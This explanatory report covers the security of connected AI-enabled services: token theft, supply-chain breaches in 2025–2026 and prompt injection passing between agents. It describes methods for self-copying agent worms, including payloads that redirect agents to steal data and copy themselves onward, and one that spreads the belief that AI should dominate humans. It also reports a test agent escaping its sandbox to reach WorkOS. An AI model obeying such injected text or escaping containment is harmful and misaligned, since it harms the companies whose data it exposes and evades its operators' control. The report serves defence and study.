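# Common Security Standards for AI-Enabled Services, and the Difficulty of Governing Connected Systems When One Part Is Compromised

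## What does it mean for one AI-enabled service to trust another?

An AI-enabled service is a software service that relies on an AI model for part of what it does, whether the company offering it runs the model itself or uses another company's. Such a company typically rents the model, keeps its records with another supplier, takes tools from a third and builds on code that strangers publish for free. Each connection gives an outside party some power over the service. A component is compromised when someone controls or alters it, its credentials or its outputs without authorization, and an attacker who compromises one party gains that party's power over others. Common security standards are meant to limit the damage by holding every connected company to shared requirements.

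In this report, one service "trusts" another when it accepts the other's code, credentials, data or instructions without checking them again. The connection through which it accepts them is called a trust dependency. The company running the first service may have good reasons for skipping the check, such as a contract or years of faultless operation, or it may have none.

### An invented company and its assistant

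Fernhill, an invented company, sells bicycle parts online and has an AI assistant on its website. The assistant can look up orders, track parcels and refund small sums. Fernhill wrote only a small part of it. The large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, belongs to a model provider, and Fernhill's software sends every conversation there over the internet. Another company hosts the database of customer records. The assistant reaches the database through a connector, which is software that links an AI service to another service, such as email, a code store or a database. Fernhill pays for the connector, and the firm that sells it runs it on its own machines. Parcel tracking comes from an outside tool, meaning a function that a model can use through the software around it. All of this relies on an open-source library, a package of free code that a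 few volunteers maintain.

The assistant is a modest example of an agent, an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, in repeated steps, with little human intervention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Suppose a customer asks about a late order. The model cannot open the database, so it writes a lookup request in an agreed format. Fernhill's software carries out the lookup through the connector, adds the answer to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then writes a request to the parcel tracker, and the software adds the tracker's answer to the same text. The model therefore writes its reply from one long document that mixes Fernhill's instructions, the customer's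 words and whatever the outside companies sent.

Fernhill can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of writing separate software for each tool. MCP is an open protocol that lets AI applications find and call tools and data sources run by others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The parcel tracker runs an MCP server, which gives the MCP client in Fernhill's assistant a list of tools with a description of each. The model reads the descriptions to pick a tool, but the parcel tracker's staff wrote them, and nothing in the protocol ensures that they are true. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles".

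### How an outside service gets an access token

The connector needs permission to read Fernhill's customer records. In the past, the owner would have given the outside company a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The company had to store the password, could reach far more than it needed, and kept its access until the owner changed the password, which also cut off every other company using it. A break-in at any of these companies exposed the password and all the data it protected.

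Most online services now use a standard called OAuth for this purpose. It replaces the password with an access token, a digital credential that lets one program act on an account at another service. In Fernhill's case, the exchange works as follows.

1. Fernhill's sales manager clicks "connect" in the connector's settings, and the connector sends her browser to the database company's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants.
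2. She signs in there and agrees to the list. Only the database company sees her password.
3. The database company sends her browser back to the connector with a code that records her consent.
4. The connector presents the code to the database company's authorisation server, together with proof of its own identity.
5. The server checks both and issues an access token.
6. The connector attaches the token to each request from then on, and the database checks the token and answers.

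In the second step, the password establishes that the person giving consent has the right to give it. After that, the token represents the consent. It has a scope, meaning the data and actions it covers, and a lifetime. The most common kind is the bearer token, a string that anyone who holds it can use.

Apps tend to be granted wider scopes than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026), which proposes a filter between apps and the accounts they draw on, reviewed 218 apps from the marketplaces of Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub. The filter could limit 139 of them to selected parts of the data, and 176 to certain kinds of action, for instance by letting an app update documents but not create or delete them.

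A connector can also keep its access long after the sales manager has stopped thinking about it. Access tokens may expire quickly, but the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the connector exchanges for new access tokens without asking the sales manager again. According to Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, OAuth 2.0 sets no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Many services have since shortened their lifetimes. Google's documentation, in a passage that a user copied into the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, says that a token can stop working if the user revokes it, if it goes unused for six months or, for tokens that cover Gmail, if the user changes the account password. A connector that runs every night uses its token too often for the six-month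 limit to apply.

There is fairly good evidence of how much people forget, at least for private accounts. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) had 214 Google users install a browser extension that listed the outside apps on their accounts. Of the 143 who had any, 33% could not recall authorising at least one of the apps they were shown, and 49% had not known that at least one had access to their account data. The apps had held access for 285 days on average. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access, and 79% said they rarely or never reviewed the list. The sample was young and recruited online, and a company with a security team should do better, but the sales manager at Fernhill went through much the same consent screen.

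### Four kinds of trust dependency

Fernhill's connections differ in what they carry, and so in what Fernhill fails to check.

Code is the most familiar thing a service trusts. When Fernhill's programmers update the assistant, their software downloads the open-source library and every other library it depends on, then runs them all with the assistant's own powers. A careful team fixes the exact version and checks the file's cryptographic fingerprint against a known one, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends. A match confirms that the file is the expected one, but not what the code does or whether the volunteer who published it still controlled the account that day. The model raises much the same problem. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, which Fernhill never sees, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone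 who tampers with them in storage or transfer can change how the model behaves and leave little trace.

The database can confirm that the connector's token is valid, but a bearer token alone does not show whether the connector company's software is using it or an intruder who copied it from the company's servers, as intruders have done in real breaches. Permissions can also go out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

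Agents can also misuse a valid credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent reads with the officer's permissions, and everyone in the channel can see its answers, so it may disclose salaries. OAuth lets software act for one person but offers no standard way to work out what every member of a channel is allowed to see.

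Content and instructions are harder to check, because a service usually queries an outside service for information it lacks. Fernhill's software can verify that the parcel tracker's answer has the right format, but it cannot independently verify where the parcel is or what the tool does on the tracker's own machines. The maintainers wrote in March on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and that most AI applications treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions.

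A shared dependency is a supplier, model or library that many services rely on, so its failure affects them together. Fernhill chose its model provider with some care, but never asked which providers the connector company and the parcel tracker use. If all three rent the same model, a compromise there reaches Fernhill by three routes, and using one company's AI to check another's adds little. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The evaluation measured mistakes rather than attacks, so it shows only that models from different suppliers can share weaknesses.

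### Data, instructions and the confused deputy

Content from outside is a risk because a model may not treat it purely as information. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads the line along with the job history and may comply.

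Engineers have mostly solved this problem in earlier systems. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an entry typed into a web form runs as a command. The fix was to send the command and the entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

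A language model receives its instructions and any untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words (unrelated to access tokens), and computes a likely next one. Developers can make prompt injection harder by putting markers around the untrusted text and by training the model to give their own instructions priority. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model less likely to comply with injected instructions without making compliance impossible. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

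How much an injection can achieve depends on the permissions of the model's software. The older idea of a confused deputy helps explain why. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for an outsider who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

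Each line of code in this story was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy says the problem was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Fernhill's assistant is in the same position. It acts for a customer, who is allowed to see one order, but it has Fernhill's access to all of them. If a customer types in a neighbour's order number, a badly built assistant will look up that order.

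Ordinary software can fix that by tying each lookup to the customer who has signed in. David C accepts that the classical problem has a remedy, but calls language models "inherently confusable", because any text they read may change what they do. He advises assuming that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can use every tool it has, and granting tools accordingly. For Fernhill, that would mean enforcing a refund limit in ordinary code, which no chat message could override.

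### Why trust passes along a chain

The connector company also buys services from other companies. Suppose it sends its error reports to a logging firm, and the reports sometimes contain customers' access tokens. Fernhill trusts the connector company, which trusts the logging firm, so an intruder at the logging firm can read Fernhill's customer records. Nobody at Fernhill has heard of the logging firm, which was not named on the consent screen.

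Trust becomes transitive in this way because each check covers only one link. The database checks the token, which is the same string whoever sends it. The sales manager approved the connector, but in practice she also approved everyone the connector company gives access to its servers, then or later. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents come to rely on. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

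People are as ready as software to trust a service because one they already trust works with it. Balash and colleagues asked survey participants what they had considered before giving an outside app access to their Google account. A few said they had allowed it because Google was involved, and one wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

However, if the connector's token covers only order numbers, the intruder at the logging firm can use it to get only order numbers. Engineers can therefore limit the reach of a compromise, meaning the services and data an attacker can affect once a given component has fallen, without knowing every firm in the chain. They do need to consider how tools work together. The Model Context Protocol maintainers observe that the danger of a tool for searching email depends on the session. The tool becomes dangerous when the agent also reads text from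 strangers and can send data out, and users routinely mix tools from several servers. Fernhill could therefore vet and approve each supplier separately and still build an unsafe system.

This is the case for a security baseline, a minimum set of requirements that every participant must meet. Fernhill will never audit the logging firm, but a rule requiring every company in the chain to keep tokens out of error reports would still protect Fernhill. Baselines for AI already exist. David C organized his advice on prompt injection around one from the European standards body ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*.

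### How common these connections are in 2026

AI applications now routinely connect to outside tools. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Query counts from a service that agents connect to are more informative. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, honeycomb.io, which uses the protocol, said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

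Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found that as of mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare." Companies mainly used agents internally, for work such as coding and research that a person or a test can check afterwards, or put tightly restricted agents in front of customers. Coding agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves are an exception, but the researchers had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across its own business functions through explicit protocols. Deliberate links between different companies' agents must be rarer still. The finding rests on conversations with a selection of firms in a fast-changing market, so it may be out of date within a year. For now, most of the exposure lies in simpler connections like Fernhill's: a rented model, a connector with a token,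 an outside tool, a library.

Some agents interact without anyone planning it. Two employees' assistants may edit the same document or calendar. Consumers have also begun to send their own agents, built on systems such as the open-source OpenClaw, to deal with companies' customer service. If one of Fernhill's customers does this, Fernhill's assistant will exchange text with an agent that Fernhill did not choose and does not control, through a chat window that Fernhill designed for people.

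## How does a breach at one supplier reach other companies?

The firm that runs Fernhill's connector holds an access token for Fernhill's customer records, and similar tokens for every other business that uses the connector. An intruder on the firm's servers can copy all the tokens and sign in to those businesses' accounts without attacking any of them directly. A breach can also spread through shared software, such as Fernhill's open-source library. If an intruder publishes a new version of the library, everyone who updates will run the intruder's code.

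Attackers used both paths repeatedly between August 2025 and November 2026 against companies that build or use AI-enabled services. They mostly stole ordinary tokens and keys, and the AI model itself rarely failed. AI products hold many of these credentials because an assistant is not much use without access to other services.

### Drift: one chat assistant and its customers

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies could link Drift to Salesforce, where many keep customer records and support correspondence. Drift then held an OAuth token for the company's Salesforce account.

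Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings on the breach by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. An intruder first gained access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store and work on code. Between March and June 2025 the intruder downloaded code from the account, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder then entered Drift's account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, and took the tokens for customers' connections.

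*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder then exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce, which answered the queries because they came with valid tokens. The researchers, who work for Google, think the main aim was to collect more credentials, since the intruder searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake.

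One victim, Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for other companies' websites, published a detailed timeline. The intruder signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent hours on the 14th counting records and learning the limits on queries, and on the 17th copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to include secrets in support cases, but some had done so. Its staff searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services, replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity. If the intruder had used the tokens first, the breach would have reached Cloudflare's customers, and could have exposed even those that had never heard of Drift.

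The intruder may already have tried something similar. On 9 August, three days before the first sign-in, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the intruder got it, but mentions other Drift customers' data as one possible source.

The Drift theft probably affected hundreds of companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare speaks of hundreds. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected, but these are only the companies that were willing to say so. The amount taken varied between companies. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reported that the intruder had accessed a small subset of its support cases. Salesforce was not the only connection involved.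 On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The same method worked again within months. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers compromised Gainsight, another supplier of business software, from late October 2025 and used its tokens on an undisclosed number of Salesforce accounts. In June 2026 an intruder compromised Klue, which sells competitive-intelligence software. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how the intruder used a previously stolen GitHub token to insert code into the service that connects Klue to its customers' other software. The code collected the customers' Salesforce tokens.

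### From Context.ai to Vercel

Companies that used Drift had chosen it, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, was not a customer of Context.ai. At least one Vercel employee, however, had used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's "AI Office Suite", a consumer product launched in June 2025 in which agents wrote documents and could act in the user's other applications.

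Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and Vercel's bulletin (2026) together describe most of the chain of events, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) explains how it began.

1. In about February 2026 a program called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and copied passwords and tokens from it. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox.
2. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's AWS account and probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some users of the office suite.
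3. One token came from the Vercel employee, who had granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used it to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
4. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not explained exactly how.
5. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.

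Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the AWS account. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, from information Vercel provided. Closing the account could not disable tokens that had already been copied, because a copied token works anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it.

Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let one employee grant such broad access to a company account, while Vercel describes a highly sophisticated attacker. Both may be right, though each company has an obvious interest in its own version. The settings seem to have mattered a good deal, since a narrower grant would have given the attacker less access at the third step.

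Vercel's customers could have protected themselves at the fifth step, though few can have known it. The attacker read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". According to Trend Micro, developers had to turn that marking on for each variable. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of further accounts, but it had given no exact figure by the time it closed the incident in October 2026. It also warned that the compromise of Context.ai's application might have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations.

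The breach may also have reached one of Vercel's customers. The customer wrote on X that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key, which the customer said had existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report. If it is correct, an infected computer at Context.ai led to the exposure of the customer's OpenAI key through an office suite the customer had probably never used.

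### Suppliers that store keys for many companies

An API key works much like an access token. A program sends it with each request, and the service bills the key's owner. Many tools for building AI applications store these keys, so a break-in at one toolmaker can expose many companies' accounts at several model providers.

In May 2026, intruders got into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, which makes tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, and probably obtained keys to customers' accounts with model providers. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that at least one customer was affected and that three more saw suspicious jumps in usage. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Box, Dropbox, Stripe and other well-known companies had probably stored keys there, and said that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse".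 Blasco's list is an outsider's guess, and none of the companies on it is known to have suffered misuse.

Later that month an intruder broke into Composio, which supplies ready-made connectors between agents and other services. According to Composio's unusually full account (2026), the intruder tried many attack patterns, which the company believes an AI model had generated, until one worked against an internal agent that monitored its systems and reported broken connectors. The intruder used that agent to reach the automated systems that repair connectors, and used those systems to register malicious tools in the protected environment where Composio runs tools for its customers. The intruder eventually ran their own code there.

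Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few others, some of which were its own test accounts. Together they made up about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. The intruder probably also had access to a store of 5,241 Composio API keys, and one of the leaked GitHub tokens gave access to Composio's own production code. These are counts of connections and keys, so the number of companies behind them is unknown.

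Some of those companies had customers of their own. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a few Hyperagent users. Mintlify (2026), which makes software for writing technical documentation, replaced the credentials that customers had given two of its products. Its GitHub and GitLab connections had never passed through Composio, so the largest category of leaked tokens included none from Mintlify.

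In early November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covered three more disclosures together. Northflank and Trigger.dev both run software for developers, and intruders at both companies accessed customers' environment variables. Northflank told customers on 30 October to replace every secret they had stored with it. According to *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), some customers had already reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, and the company had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers were affected. In Trigger.dev's *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026) writes that the attacker reached the variables of "a subset of organizations", but also gives no number.

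### Intrusions without a thief

WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, noticed on 30 October 2026 that someone had copied records in bulk from an internal sales tool. The tool was reachable from the internet by mistake, and it accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. It also combined data from several systems, so the intruder could read customers' contact details, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported signs of AI-assisted attack software and discussed the growing use of such software in real intrusions.

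A security researcher read the notice and contacted WorkOS. The researcher had been testing AI hacking ability when the agent under test escaped its isolated environment and made its way to WorkOS. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says that an independent forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against the company's logs and confirmed this account. The researcher also confirmed deleting the data without sharing it. WorkOS found no sign that the agent had reached its production services, so customers lost some privacy but kept control of their accounts. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent had also entered external services with no outside attacker involved.

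### LiteLLM: poisoned releases in March and October

An attacker who spreads through code does not need access to the next victim's accounts at the start, because the victim's own machines download the attacker's code, often automatically.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, so the machine running it often holds access keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public index from which programmers download Python packages. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) explains that the code started automatically, collected credentials and files, and sent them to an outside server. The attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, a tool LiteLLM used to scan software for security flaws, and through it obtained a token that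 let them publish under LiteLLM's name.

PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026). Anyone who updated in that time should assume that the attackers have their credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* exempts one of its own installation methods, which fixes the exact version of each package and so never fetched the bad ones. Nobody has confirmed how many organisations lost anything. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of systems "may have" downloaded the packages. Security Arsenal's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack (SANDCLOCK/TeamPCP)* (2026) cites other firms' reports of 2,038 code repositories with exposed credentials. Both publishers sell security services, and neither figure measures how many of the stolen credentials were used.

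LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), drawing on the company's investigation, traces the new attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a system that the company used to run its agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

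On 10 October an attacker used it to extract a GitHub token that the agents in that system needed to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave access to every repository. The attacker used this access to capture the tokens of two engineers who could approve releases.

Normally that would not have been enough, because a release needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But that week the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. It installed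 a back door and stole credentials, so the attack had combined the credential path and the code path by using stolen tokens to release code that stole more of them.

### TanStack and OpenAI's signing certificates

In May 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into TanStack, a common open-source library that programmers download from npm, an index of JavaScript packages. The code reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the code then stole a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that those employees could open.

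Those repositories included the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. An operating system uses the signature to check that an app comes from the company named on it, so a thief with the certificates might have been able to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no sign of this, nor of any access to customer data. It replaced the certificates anyway, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI apps. After an earlier attack on another package, OpenAI had started to install settings that would have blocked the download, but the two computers had not yet received them.

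Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, fared worse. The attackers obtained the credential of an automated account that Grafana used to deliver code. On 14 May they used it to make their first malicious change and began copying the company's repositories. The next day they published an extortion demand. Grafana's security team learned of the demand on the morning of 16 May and confirmed the compromise that evening.

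### Why the Mixpanel breach stayed small

OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025, an attacker exported Mixpanel data that included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers of some of those people. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the data contained no passwords, API keys or authentication tokens.

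Drift and Mixpanel were both add-ons to a company's website. But Drift stored tokens that gave access to its customers' accounts on other services, while Mixpanel, according to OpenAI's report, held only information that OpenAI's website had sent it. An intruder could read that information but could not use it to sign in to anything. The remaining danger was email fraud, since a message that mentions a real account number looks more convincing. The Mixpanel breach went no further, but it may still have affected many people. OpenAI never published a number, and a month later it added some ChatGPT users to its description of those affected.

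The difference also shows up among Drift's customers. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift on its website but had never linked it to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Okta, which sells sign-in software, did have the link, and the attackers tried the stolen tokens on its account, but Okta says its security controls blocked them. Any customer could have checked which internet addresses Drift tokens were being used from. This control follows from Salesloft's advice to its partners, since Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of addresses and a token used from any other address was suspect.

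### What the cases share, and what they leave out

The intruders rarely began with anything that looked important. Composio's agent was there to report faults, and the LiteLLM key was in a configuration file. GitHub credentials were involved in the Drift, Klue, Composio, Grafana and second LiteLLM cases, probably because a company's code store often contains both secrets and the means to change its software. Several credentials also gave more access, or stayed valid for longer, than their owners needed. The confirmed numbers are much less complete than the accounts of how the intruders moved.

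| Case | First component lost | Trust dependency used | Next victims | Confirmed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account | OAuth tokens for Salesforce and email | Drift's customers | 22 companies by September 2025 |
| Context.ai, 2026 | An employee's computer | OAuth token with "Allow All" permissions | Vercel, then its customers | Vercel; no figure for customers |
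| Braintrust, 2026 | An AWS account | Stored model keys | Its customers | At least 1, with 3 more reporting odd usage |
| Composio, 2026 | An internal monitoring agent | OAuth tokens and API keys | Users of its connectors | 5,001 GitHub connections |
| Klue, 2026 | A GitHub token | OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Its customers | More than a dozen, according to SecurityWeek |
| Northflank and Trigger.dev, 2026 | Not disclosed | Stored environment variables | Their customers | No figure |
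| WorkOS, 2026 | An internal sales tool | Customer data held by WorkOS | Its customers | No figure |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The Trivy scanner | Package updates | LiteLLM, then its users | No figure for users |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A master key | Package updates | Its users | No figure |
| TanStack, 2026 | The TanStack library | Package updates | Companies including OpenAI and Grafana Labs | 2 computers at OpenAI |
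| Mixpanel, 2025 | Part of Mixpanel's systems | Data sent for analysis | Some OpenAI users | No figure |

Most of this evidence comes from the breached companies. Their reports are better than anyone else's because they have the logs, but they also have legal and commercial reasons to withhold details. When Salesloft published Mandiant's first findings, CyberScoop listed what was missing: how the attackers had entered the GitHub account, how they had got from there into Drift's AWS account, and why the tokens were stored where they were. The later summary of the investigation adds some details, including the use of Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets, but still omits how the attackers first got in.

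Early accounts are also often wrong. Trend Micro first dated the Context.ai compromise to June 2024, which would have meant the attacker had access for 22 months instead of about two. It also had to withdraw its claim about how widely customers' secrets were exposed. LiteLLM concedes on its incident blog (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) that parts of its updates during the October investigation "were later proven to be inaccurate or incomplete". For a few days, WorkOS's customers had reason to think a criminal had their data.

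Companies seldom report breaches that didn't spread. If a token stolen from a supplier gives the thief no access to customers' systems, the customers have nothing to announce, and the supplier may never learn that anyone tried to use it. Okta and Sophos are exceptions, but both sell security products, so reporting that their defenses held is good advertising. Without more such reports, it is impossible to work out what share of supplier breaches spread. The published cases also leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Context.ai might have missed the theft of its users' tokens if Vercel had not traced its own intruder back to them.

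## How do malicious instructions pass from one AI system to another?

The intruders in those breaches mostly stole credentials or altered software. AI-enabled services are also open to a kind of attack that ordinary software is not, because a language model may act on any text it reads. If one agent follows an attacker's instructions, it can repeat them in its output, and a second agent that reads the output may follow them too. The attacker doesn't need a password for the second agent or a flaw in its code.

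Malicious instructions could reach Fernhill through its parcel tracker. Suppose the tracking company starts using an agent to summarise couriers' notes, and someone posing as a courier adds a note containing instructions for AI models. The tracking company's agent copies those instructions into its delivery summary. Fernhill's assistant, which has permission to issue refunds, requested that summary, so it reads the instructions alongside the customer's question.

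### Entry, execution, copying and acceptance

An instruction that spreads in this way usually goes through four stages.

1. It enters the first agent through something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a courier's note.
2. The agent executes it, for example by looking up records or changing a file.
3. The agent copies the instruction into its own output. Attackers usually ask for this outright, as a chain letter asks its readers to send copies to their friends.
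4. Another agent receives the output and accepts the instruction as a genuine request, which starts the cycle again.

An ordinary prompt injection stops after the second stage, but some agents pass the instructions on without carrying out the harmful part. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm, an attack that spreads by itself, for agents that run on OpenClaw. One of the models they tested, Kimi-K2.5, stored the attacker's text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the harmful command in only 48%.

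Zhang and colleagues attribute the last stage to the weakness behind all prompt injection, which is that the agent cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from those of a stranger in a group chat. In one recorded run, an infected agent welcomed a newcomer and told it to add some setup steps to its configuration. In its written reasoning, the newcomer treated this as a task to complete. It added the steps and gave the same welcome to a third agent that joined later.

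### The first experiments

Three groups of researchers demonstrated self-copying attacks in 2024. One group built Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such a worm was feasible.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text. Its simulated agents ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that processes both images and text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its album and sent it with a question to the other, which saved the image in its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it whatever the topic and, after seeing it, would produce a harmful sentence fixed in advance. In groups of 256 agents, with the image in a single album at the start,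 more than 99% had produced the sentence by the 24th round.

The paper is best known for its claim about a million agents, which were simulated and all ran the same model. To save computation, the simulation started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one, and almost every agent was infected before the 32nd round. Written instructions, tested in a group of 256 agents, infected none. The result shows how fast an attack can spread once it works nearly every time, but that attack was an image computed for a particular model.

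*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in chains of agents, where the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined its work. The attacker's text told each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its tools and pass the whole text on, and it included a space for collecting data along the way. In the data-theft version, one agent read the attacker's text in a document, another added private records to the text, and a third wrote code to send the records to the attacker. The written instructions worked better on the stronger model, GPT-4o.

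Lee and Tiwari also tested an instruction that did not copy itself. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, this instruction had difficulty getting past the second agent, while the self-copying one continued down the chain. When all the agents shared the full conversation, however, the non-copying instruction was better at stealing data from longer chains, probably because copying gave each agent one more task to get wrong.

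GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But when GPT-4o followed the malicious instructions, it copied the text more accurately and did the harmful tasks more competently, so the attack succeeded more often against the better model. Both models are now old, and newer ones vary considerably in how they respond.

### Messages between agents

The simplest way for malicious instructions to pass between AI systems is through messages, since agents that work together have to read what the others write. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents worked on a shared coding project and one of them was given a belief to spread using only direct messages. The beliefs ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as a love of whales, to harmful ones, such as the view that AI systems should dominate humans. The researchers had another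 model rewrite the first agent's instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if it ended up advocating the belief in its own memory file.

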